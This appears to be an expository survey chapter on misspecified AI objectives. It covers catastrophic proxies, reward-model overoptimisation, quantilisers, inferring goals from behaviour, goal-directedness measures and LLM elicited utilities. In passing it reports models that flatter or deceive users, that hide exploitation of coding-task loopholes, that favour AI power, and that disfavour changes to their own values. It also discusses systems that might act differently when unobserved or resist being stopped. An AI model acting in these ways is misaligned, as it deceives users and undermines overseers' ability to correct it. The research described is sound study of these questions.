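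The second case is a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both value functions are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. The test now requires the chance that f and g differ by more than α at a randomly sampled state to be below β, so small differences are allowed everywhere but large ones must be rare. Cross and colleagues prove that for every f, some catastrophic g passes this test, however small α and β are.

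Their proof builds one. Take a world with a single dimension, where states run from 0 to 1 and the human value of state x is simply x, so state 0 is the worst. Let α be 0.1 and β be 0.001, and let the test sample states uniformly. The construction has three steps:

- lower every value above 0.95 to 0.95, and raise every value below 0.05 to 0.05, so that no state scores 1 any longer;
- add a thin spike at state 0 that rises to 1 and is only 0.0003 wide;
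- add a thin downward spike somewhere else, for example at 0.5, because g must also reach 0.

The first step changes no value by more than 0.05, which the test allows. The two spikes together cover 0.0009 of the world, which is less than β. The system therefore passes, but the state it rates highest is the one people rate lowest. Someone who compared f and g at 1,000 random states would have about a 74% chance of missing the spike at 0.

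A moderately powerful system might not find the spike either. Suppose it is a Boltzmann optimiser that starts from a uniform distribution. At power k = 100, it ends up in the spike less than 1% of the time, and the average human value is about 0.96. At k = 210, it ends up there about half the time, and at k = 300 about 98% of the time. A developer who tracked results as k rose from 0 to 100 would see steady improvement and no sign that human value would collapse at higher power.

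### Counting everything but weighting it wrongly

Cross and colleagues' third case is an objective that rises with every attribute people care about but trades them off differently than people do. Suppose people value a world at 2a + b, where a and b are attributes that can't be negative and can't add up to more than 10. The system values it at a + 2b, so it chooses a = 0 and b = 10, which people rate at 10. They could have had 20 with a = 10 and b = 0.

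In this example, choosing at random would have served people just as well. The average of all the possible worlds is a = b = 3.3, which people also rate at 10.

The value people can lose to a wrong weighting depends on which states of the world are possible. Cross and colleagues consider the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the set of possible states is bounded, some wrongly weighted objective is η-catastrophic exactly when people rate some state on the frontier at η or less. In the example, the frontier is the line a + b = 10, and its worst point for people is worth 10, so an objective that rises with both attributes can lose them at most half of the possible value. If people valued the world at 100a + b, the same point would be worth 10 out of a possible 1,000.

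The shape of the frontier also matters. If the limit is on a² + b², which can't exceed 100, instead of on a + b, gaining the last bit of b means giving up a lot of a. The system therefore chooses a mix, a = 4.5 and b = 8.9. People rate that at 17.9 out of a possible 22.4, a loss of 20% instead of 50%. An objective of this kind could lead to the worst state of all only if that state were on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues say is possible but not very natural.

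The correlation between two objectives is a poor guide to what happens when one of them is optimised. If a and b vary independently and by similar amounts, the two objectives in the first example have a high correlation of 0.8. Along the frontier, however, every increase in one objective comes with an equal decrease in the other, so their correlation is −1, and the frontier is where a powerful optimiser ends up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore recommends validating a proxy under the same pressures it will face in use. It adds that not every proxy is harmful, and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make the result worse.

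### From possible errors to probable ones

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic objectives exist, but they don't prove that training produces them. They call the objective in their continuous case unnatural, and would expect the most natural objectives to pass a strict test and be well aligned. To cause a catastrophe, an accidental spike would have to appear at exactly the worst state. A spike in a random place would more probably lead to a state of middling value, at least in the one-dimensional example.

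Estimating the danger requires a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce, and researchers have not agreed on one. Some evidence suggests that the inductive bias of neural networks favours simple functions, so researchers could assign simpler objectives higher probabilities. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function, and Cross and colleagues point out that the choice of language can make any given objective as probable or improbable as one likes. To make a useful estimate, researchers would have to identify which language a real training process resembles.

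Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further by treating both human preferences and the environment as random. Their results therefore concern what tends to happen. They compare two ways of acting without knowing what people want:

- A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
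- A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective will rearrange the world into something that may look nothing like ours.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes tends toward catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. They measure this information in bits, so answers to a million yes-or-no questions provide at most a million bits.

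The result depends heavily on those conditions. In the cases Marklund and colleagues have in mind, the vast majority of outcomes have almost no value, so a system that aims at the wrong one will rarely reach a good one by luck. They also assume that, given human preferences, the proxy contains no further information about the environment. That assumption fits a system that discovers strategies its designers never imagined better than it fits ordinary development, where people can see what a system does and direct their next corrections at those outcomes.

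The argument also applies only to objectives that rate outcomes. If developers instead train a system to imitate human actions, they rate its actions directly, but they can't reward it for a result that nobody knows how to reach, such as a cure for cancer.

### Measuring the distance between two objectives

Developers might be able to limit the damage in advance if they could measure how far a learned objective is from the intended one. Counting errors would not be enough, because some kinds of error cause far more regret than others. In the railway example, suppose the system rated the crash correctly but gave the best state 0 instead of 0.9. It would choose the second-best state, for a regret of 0.2. Overrating the crash by 1.0 gives a regret of 0.9.

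*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a bound on regret that explains the difference. With f as the true objective and g as the proxy, the bound simplifies to

regret ≤ (highest value of f) − (highest value of g) + (largest amount by which g overrates any option)

The bound gives 0.9 − 1.0 + 1.0 = 0.9 for the railway and 20 − 20 + 10 = 10 for the wrongly weighted objective, and both equal the regret exactly. An underrated option matters only if no other good option has a reasonably accurate rating, but a single overrated option anywhere can be the one the system chooses. To use the bound, developers would need to know the largest overestimate among all possible options, which a random test can easily miss.

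In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) compare whole objectives using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). They wanted an alternative to training a system on a learned reward and watching what it does, because a system can behave well even when its learned reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system learns to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the system does what the user wants. If A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the user's least favourite.

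EPIC works in two steps. The first removes a difference called potential shaping, which doesn't affect the best behaviour. For example, a designer might give a robot points for each step toward a station and deduct the same points for each step away. These points cancel out over a long journey, so the best route stays the same. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of situations, and the distance is

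√((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

This measure is 0 for equivalent objectives and 1 for exactly opposed ones. Doubling all the rewards, or adding a constant to each, doesn't change it.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most proportional to the EPIC distance, even in untested environments. The constant of proportionality depends on K, which measures how much more often an optimal system visits any situation than that situation appears in the sample. K can be very large. Suppose there are a million situations, half worth 0 and half worth 1 per step, and the proxy is correct except that it assigns 2 to one of the situations worth 0. The distance, ignoring the shaping step, is only 0.002. But a system that can stay in the overrated situation forever will do so, which makes K a million. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the theorem then guarantees only that the regret is below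 a number over 200,000, when the highest possible total reward is 10.

A small EPIC distance is therefore reassuring only if the sample covers what a powerful system would do. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies another weakness. EPIC's first step evaluates a learned reward in situations unlike any in its training data, where its values may be inaccurate.

EPIC gives no lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues show that no distance could give one for every environment, because in a world where actions have no effect, even a terrible objective causes no regret. *STARC* (2023) avoids this problem by defining its distances for a known environment. These distances bound worst-case regret from above and below. When the distance is small, switching to behaviour that scores at least as well on the proxy can't reduce the true objective's score by much, but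 when the distance is large, some such switch reduces it a lot.

Both methods require comparing the learned objective with the true one, or with a good substitute for it. Researchers have the true objective in benchmarks they design themselves, but nobody has a written reward function for the long-run future of humanity.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers already optimise language models against an imperfect proxy. They train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effects of optimising too much against a reward model. Asking people to rate every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements,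 optimised language models against those, and checked the results with the gold model.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. In one method, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best. For this method, a simple formula fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If the peak is at d = 2, picking the best of about 150 answers would reach it, and picking the best of about 24 million would lose all of the gain. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

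These measurements are old and come from small models, and the gold model was only a substitute for human judgement. But they show that the rise and fall in the recommender example can occur in trained networks. Neth cites more recent signs of the same problem, including models that flatter and deceive users because users reward it, and models that exploit loopholes in coding tasks and hide it.

A common safeguard is to penalise a language model for moving far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, shows that this can fail if the reward model's very large overestimates are not rare enough. For example, a model that gives a useless answer 0.1% of the time has hardly changed, but if the reward model scores that answer at 10,000, the average score rises by 10.

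*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training, and describes some that do damage much earlier in training. Suppose the average answer scores 0.2 at the start, the best possible answer would score 1, and a bad answer scores 0.5. If the bad answer turns up more often than the best one, training can push the model toward it and stall there, though not permanently, because it scores above average. This error can hold back a system that would have done well with more training, whereas a thin spike is dangerous only under strong optimisation.

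### Systems that don't take the best option

If seeking the highest score is dangerous, one remedy is to build systems that don't. Jessica Taylor proposed one such design, the quantiliser, in 2016. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what a careful person might do, and ranks the actions by its objective. It then draws at random from the top share q of that distribution instead of taking the best action. If q is 1%, the quantiliser picks from the top 1% of what that person might have done.

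A quantiliser can't make any action more than 1/q times as probable as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm can't grow by more than that factor either. In the earlier one-dimensional world with a spike at its worst state, a quantiliser with a uniform base distribution and a q of 1% lands in the spike about 0.16% of the time and otherwise in a state that people rate above 0.95. The average human value is about 0.97, compared with 0 for a maximiser of the same objective.

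Quantilisers protect people from rare, large overestimates, but they help much less when the error is spread across most outcomes, as when the objective gives the most weight to the wrong thing. If the system values a + 2b where people value 2a + b, with a + b at most 10, a quantiliser with a q of 10% and a uniform base distribution achieves an average human value of about 10.7. This is barely better than the 10 that a maximiser would achieve, or that a random choice would achieve on average.

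The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is, and it weakens over many decisions. If a careful person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with each decision, a quantiliser with a q of 1% may have a chance of one in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is then up to 63%.

Another approach is to let a system optimise fully but interrupt it in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility keeps rising if people replace the proxy often enough, always choosing the attributes that matter most at that moment, and if the system doesn't waste resources. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute, which they couldn't do in the first place. He suggests the cruder rule of stopping when things start getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. People would have to notice the decline, which could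 be hard if the effects arrive late or have several causes, and the system would have to let them stop it.

Marklund and colleagues similarly find that, in their model, limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. In the spike example, the right limit would be a power of around 100, well short of the 210 at which the worst state becomes as likely as all the others together. To calculate that limit, a developer would need to know where g was wrong, and could then correct g instead.

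## Inferring the objective from behaviour

Developers have to find out what a system's objective is before they can correct a wrong one. One approach is to watch what the system does and infer a goal that its actions would serve.

### From actions to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour the best choice. Engineers have applied it to self-driving vehicles, because even cooperative drivers find it hard to describe everything they care about on the road.

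The method compares what the agent does with what it could have done. If the agent acts optimally, its choice must lead to at least as much long-run reward as any alternative, so each comparison rules out some possible rewards. Suppose an agent at a fork always walks to x instead of y, which is just as close. An observer learns only that x is worth at least as much as y. Rewards of 1 for x and 0 for y fit this behaviour, but so do 1 and 0.9, or 5 and −3.

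Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why the answer is not unique:

- a reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits anything the agent does;
- adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes the best behaviour;
- two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere may lead to the same behaviour in the environment under observation.

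Observers can ignore rescaling, and they usually have reason to think that an agent cares about something. The main difficulty is that different rewards can produce the same behaviour in one environment, though new environments can tell them apart. For example, an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to x might care only about x, or it might also get a smaller reward at y and pass through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the route. An observer can test this by moving the walls so that y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If the agent then goes to y, y has some value to it. If each step of delay also reduces a reward's value by 20%, y must be worth at least 0.8^7, or about a fifth, of what x is worth.

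Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design the environments freely needs very few of them. Suppose there are 1,024 states. The observer arranges them in pairs and lets the agent either stay in a state or move to its partner, which reveals the better state of each pair. One experiment covers all 512 pairs, because the observer sees what the agent would do in every state. Ten such experiments find the best state, and ten more find the worst. In every other state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. By adjusting the odds seven times, the observer can estimate each state's value to within a hundredth of the range from worst to best, so the whole ranking takes 27 experiments. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the same kind of lottery to define utility.

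Amin and Singh call such complete freedom unrealistic, and they also study an observer who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best standard method they tried was off by more than 5 points, on average, on the square it misjudged most. Choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many rewards as possible worked better.

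AI developers have more of this freedom than a psychologist studying a mouse, because they can easily build simulated environments. But the result holds only if the agent acts optimally and treats its choices in each environment as real. The states also have to include the ones that matter, and nobody can offer a system a real choice between two futures for the galaxy, although researchers can ask it to choose between descriptions of them.

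### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They consider an AI system inferring a human's preferences, but their argument applies equally to people inferring an AI system's objective. They describe an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes any mistakes and biases.

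Suppose a robot nurse has a bottle of medicine and a bottle of poison, and always gives patients the medicine. At least three descriptions fit:

| Reward for giving medicine | Reward for giving poison | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Gives medicine whatever the rewards are |

The first robot is competent and its objective is to help people. The second robot's objective is to poison people, but it plans so badly that it always does the opposite. Observing them with more patients would not show which is which, because both would treat each patient the same way. If developers gave each robot a better planner, the first would carry on as before, but the second would start handing out poison.

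Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. So someone who infers a reward from behaviour and maximises it can't rule out regret of at least half the maximum possible.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the second description, perverse as it is. If we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description, the perverse version needs little more than two extra minus signs. The third description is simpler still, since it only restates the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a human being would be long, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one can make any description short.

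The result also limits what Yudkowsky's description-length test can establish, because "it tries to lose and is perfectly bad at losing" shortens the record of his chess program's play almost as much as "it tries to win and is good at it".

To choose between such descriptions, an observer needs assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People often agree about one another's motives because they share many of these assumptions. A common technical assumption is that the agent chooses better options more often than worse ones. This excludes the would-be poisoner, but it can mislead when an agent makes the same mistake repeatedly. For example, it would suggest that a man who misses his train every morning wants to miss it, when he probably doesn't.

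Developers are in a better position with an AI system, because they can assign it goals and see how well it pursues them. If a model wins at chess when told to win and loses when told to lose, its planner can serve either goal. It would be strange if the same planner worked against goals the model acquired in training. A capable model that appears to pursue one goal is therefore unlikely to have the opposite goal and be planning against it. The model could still behave well in tests because it competently pursues a different goal that good behaviour happens to serve there.

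### Predicting decisions in a new setting

An observer who knew a system's objective would still need to know what the system believed about a new setting to predict what it would do there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far past behaviour can support such predictions. They assume that the system chooses whatever its model of the world predicts will give the highest expected utility, and that observers can see how much utility each past decision produced.

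The main assumption is that the system is "grounded" in its training environment, meaning that its model of the world gives the correct probabilities for everything that might follow each decision it could take there. This is plausible for a system that has tried all the options many times, but it doesn't constrain the system's beliefs about other environments. Many models of the world can give the same probabilities in the training environment and different probabilities in a new one.

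A system is weakly predictable in a new setting if observers can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. They can rule out a decision only if the system assigns higher expected utility to some alternative under every model that fits the data. The preference gap is the alternative's expected utility minus the decision's. Observers calculate the smallest gap that any of these models allows, and if it is above zero, the system will not take the worse decision.

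Suppose the new setting fixes some condition that used to vary, and that utility runs from 0 to 1. The training cases in which the condition already held show what each decision does under it. The other cases don't, because the people or situations in them may differ in hidden ways. The gap between the alternative and the decision in question is therefore lowest if, in all of those other cases, the alternative would have failed completely and the decision would have succeeded completely. Observers can rule out the decision if the alternative still comes out ahead under that assumption, and Bellot and colleagues prove that they can't otherwise.

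One example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments and tries to maximise recoveries. In training, 40% of patients had a certain blood pressure. The system will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At that level in training, and recovered | 20% | 40% |
| At that level in training, and did not recover | 20% | 0% |
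| At another level in training | 60% | 60% |
| Lowest possible recovery rate with the second drug | 20% | 40% |
| Highest possible recovery rate with the second drug | 80% | 100% |

Everyone who took treatment 1 at the relevant level recovered, but its recovery rate could still be as low as 40%, and treatment 0's could be as high as 80%. The lower bound on the preference gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The lower bound in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both bounds are negative, so observers can't rule out either treatment.

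Bellot and colleagues confirm this by constructing two models of the world that both match the training data exactly. With the second drug, one model predicts recovery rates of 20% for treatment 0 and 80% for treatment 1, and the other predicts 80% and 40%. A system with the first model would choose treatment 1, and a system with the second would choose treatment 0.

Weaker assumptions make the bounds worse. The lowest possible value is −1, at which the data reveal nothing about the system's choice.

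| What observers assume | Lower bound on the gap in favour of treatment 1 | Lower bound on the gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs match the training data and the objective is known | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs differ from the data by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The system pursues a proxy with an unknown relation to recovery | −1 | −1 |

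Observers also learn nothing if they know that the cause of patients' blood pressure will change but not how it will change. But observing a system that is grounded in several environments can narrow the bounds, and so can knowledge of causes. For example, if observers knew that no hidden trait, such as general fitness, affected both blood pressure and recovery, patients with the relevant blood pressure would be a better guide to the other patients.

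### Power that no test contains

These bounds are discouraging for a system that will one day have far more power than it had in testing. Suppose a new condition was equally common in training under both decisions. Even if one decision always succeeded under that condition and the other always failed, observers could rule out the failing one only if the condition had held in more than half of the training cases. If the condition is that nobody can stop or correct the system, and it never held in training, the bounds on every decision's value are 0 and 1. Observers then cannot rule out any decision from behaviour alone, however many tests the system has passed.

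The objection that the bounds allow absurd beliefs is a good one, but it doesn't resolve the problem of a hidden proxy. A real system capable of running a civilisation would understand the world well, so its beliefs about the new setting would mostly be true. Observers who understood the setting equally well could then work out what the system believed, and could predict its choice if they also knew its objective. But two objectives can agree at a small scale and diverge at a large one, and more accurate beliefs only help a system pursue whichever objective it has.

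Tests that gradually give the system more power would narrow the gap between testing and deployment, but they can't close it as long as the last step gives the system something it has never had. Bellot and colleagues hope their results will encourage researchers to work out, or design, the models of the world inside AI systems instead of relying on behaviour.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A more modest aim is to measure how strongly a system pursues a given goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this by quantifying Dennett's intentional stance. A system is goal-directed toward a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues the goal helps predict its behaviour.

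In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time. For each possible rate of success at getting cheese, the method finds the most random behaviour that achieves that rate, so that it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond the goal. It then picks whichever of these behaviours best predicts the mouse's actual moves. Here that is a forecast of 80%, which has an average log probability of

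0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

A coin toss would have an average of ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get the maximum score, 0.69.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because "it avoids cheese" predicts its moves perfectly. The score therefore measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, not whether the mouse likes cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative when an agent does worse than chance.

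They prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through certain nearer events, it must look at least as goal-directed toward those events as toward the outcome. For example, a system steering toward some state of the world next week must show signs of this in how it affects the world tomorrow. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait centuries to find signs of a long-run goal. Identifying the goal is still difficult, because energy, money and computers are useful for almost any plan.

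Searching for an agent's unknown goal can also produce one that is too narrow. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents in a small grid where the goal was to reach a certain region without falling off a cliff. Enlarging the region made it easier to reach, so reaching it was weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it. But the agents always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a search over possible goals found that aiming only for those squares would produce much the same behaviour.

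A system's goal-directedness score depends heavily on what we choose to measure. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so computing a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would be uninformative. A system strongly directed toward something nobody thought to measure may get a low score. The score also depends on which situations the system is in.

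### How hard language models try

If a model fails at a task, it may lack the ability or may not be making full use of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring a model's abilities first. Their definition is

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (best score its abilities allow − random score)

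Suppose random choices build a tower 15 cm high, and a model's measured abilities should allow 18 cm. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, it gains 2 cm of the expected 3 cm over random choices, so its goal-directedness is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. A less capable model that fully uses its abilities scores 1, even if its tower is shorter than a more capable model's.

Eight models performed tasks with toy blocks in a text-based world. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error. A separate task, estimating the height of a single block, tested how well the model could measure. Other tasks required dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random events disturbed the model's moves and excerpts from Wikipedia distracted it.

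Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't take them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with the encouragement, performance stayed far below what the model's abilities allowed.

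The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, and in mostly the same order when the researchers measured how persistently each model rebuilt a falling tower. This suggests that the measure captures something about the models and not just about each task. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers also tried models trained to reason at length, but excluded them because these models often made up the environment's replies.

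Everitt and colleagues measured only how directed a model was toward the goal in its prompt. A model that stopped taking measurements early may have been effectively pursuing another aim, such as keeping its answers short, which training often rewards. A low score therefore doesn't rule out that the model was strongly pursuing a goal nobody assigned.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines how consistently a language model agent pursues a goal when researchers alter its environment. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal first. But harder tasks affected its behaviour, and so did irrelevant features that looked like goals. An observer who saw the agent turn toward one of these features could easily infer an objective that it didn't have.

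### Whether there is anything to measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Part of its case is that in unusual situations, an agent with a goal can behave just like one without it. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wants cheese has no better strategy than wandering at random, so observers can't tell it from a mouse that doesn't care. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, observers also can't tell whether the mouse wants to reach it.

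Rajcic and Søgaard's deeper objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, something yellow, or to keep other mice from eating it. All these goals predict the same run, so a researcher has to choose one before measuring anything. They conclude that a score measures how well a system fits the researcher's chosen model of it, and is not a property of the system alone.

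They add that the usual methods treat everything around the agent as a passive environment. But if two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable as the options increase.

MacDermott and colleagues give the mouse a score of 0 when nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese. They interpret this as a lack of evidence, not as proof that the mouse has no goal. This is the right interpretation for a grid without cheese, and an observer would have to add cheese to learn more.

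The best reply to the deeper objection is that a measurement that depends on a choice can still be objective once someone has made that choice. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but observers who state which they used will agree on the answer. Similarly, researchers can state which goal and outcomes they are asking about, and anyone can check the resulting score. They can also test levels of detail against each other, for example by replacing the cheese with yellow plastic to see whether the mouse was looking for food or for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions.

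The reply works less well for long-run objectives. "Help people" and "help people while they can still switch me off" are also descriptions at different levels of detail, but testing which one fits a system would require giving it power that people can't take back. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest observing agents in realistic simulations, where researchers could see how behaviour develops without first deciding what counts as a goal. A simulation could imitate such power safely, but it would be informative only if the system behaved as it would in reality. A system able to recognise the simulation might behave differently.

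## Asking language models which outcomes they prefer

Researchers can describe two outcomes to a language model and ask which one it prefers, even if the outcomes would be unsafe to bring about in a test. If the model's answers to many such questions are consistent, they form a ranking, and researchers can fit numbers to it. These numbers are called the model's elicited utilities.

### From forced choices to utilities

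In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, so a model that picked the same outcome 16 times preferred it with 80% confidence.

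Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. The researchers asked about only 8,965 of them, choosing mostly pairs that looked close and outcomes that had come up least often. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats each outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a language model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

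where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. For example, suppose the square root is 1 for every pair. If a language model chooses A over B 84% of the time, the mean for A is 1 higher than the mean for B. If it chooses B over C 69% of the time, that gap is 0.5. The gap between A and C must then be 1.5, so the language model should choose A over C 93% of the time. Researchers can check such predictions on pairs they left out of the fit.

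On these held-out pairs, the utilities fitted to GPT-4o predicted which outcome it preferred 92.0% of the time. The figure for a program that answered at random was 50.3%. More capable models tended to be more predictable. Across the 23 models in the study, prediction accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If a coin toss settled each comparison, a quarter would.

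Some answers depended on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, but it had a clear preference when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models repeat one letter to express indifference, and counting such cases as 50–50 improved the fit. The rankings changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or placed them after a long programming task.

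In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its possible results. The models also valued steps according to the outcomes they led to. In one test, Bob either works hard for a promotion, with a 70% chance of getting it, or doesn't, with a 20% chance. The researchers checked whether a model's utilities for working hard and not working hard matched the expected utilities calculated from these probabilities and its utilities for the two possible endings. The match improved with capability, but not when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

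### Reading utilities from inside the network

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside three Llama models, using linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a network's internal activity, with weights chosen to predict some quantity. The researchers trained the probe to predict a single outcome's mean and variance from the activity that represented it. The probe predicted the choices of a model with 1 billion parameters little better than chance, but for a model with 70 billion, it was almost as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the model's answers.

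The larger network therefore contains information about how it will rank an outcome, but a probe can't show that the network uses this information to decide anything. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small Qwen model. A probe at layer 26 could read with 99.2% accuracy whether the model preferred a sooner or a later reward. But changing the internal activity to shift that preference worked best at layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at layer 26.

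### What the models preferred

Some of the preferences were troubling. The researchers offered models different numbers of lives in different countries, and found that the utility of saving N lives closely followed a curve of the form

a ln N + b

They calculated exchange rates from these curves and found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some humans.

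A large exchange rate need not reflect a strong preference. Suppose two countries have the same a, but b is higher by 0.23 for one of them. If a is 1, a life there is worth about 1.26 lives in the other country. If a is 0.1, it is worth about ten, because when a model hardly responds to the number of lives, it takes many more of them to make up for a small difference in b. A rate of ten to one could therefore come from a mild bias in a model that is nearly indifferent to how many lives are at stake. That would still be a serious fault in a system that advised on disaster relief, but it would be a different fault from a strong bias against Americans.

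More capable models tended to give lower rankings to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, although a few capable models did not. Most models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI other kinds of power, and outcomes in which AI systems similar to themselves multiplied. These two preferences varied little with capability.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models rank changes to their own values. For each pair of outcomes, they added a third, a future in which the model's preference between the two had reversed. A model that gives lower utility to reversals of its stronger preferences ranks large changes to its values as worse than small ones. This pattern was more pronounced in more capable models, as one would expect from the argument for goal preservation. They note that it does not show that models resist changes in practice. The pattern may not even be specific to a model's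 own values, since a model that prefers less poverty to a kayak might dislike any AI having the opposite preference. Asking the same questions about a different AI would help distinguish these explanations.

### Money now or later

To measure how models discount the future, Mazeika and colleagues offered them $1,000 immediately or between $500 and $30,000 after one to 60 months. The answers of more capable models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay t has the weight

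1 ÷ (1 + kt)

Hyperbolic discounting reduces an outcome's weight by a smaller percentage with each further month of delay, while exponential discounting reduces it by the same percentage every month. People also tend to discount hyperbolically.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that models discount delayed rewards three to eight times less steeply than people do. Their human comparison group had a discount rate, k, of about 0.013 per day, so a reward 100 days away had 43% of the weight of an immediate one. With a k of 0.004, which is in the range for the models, it would have 71%.

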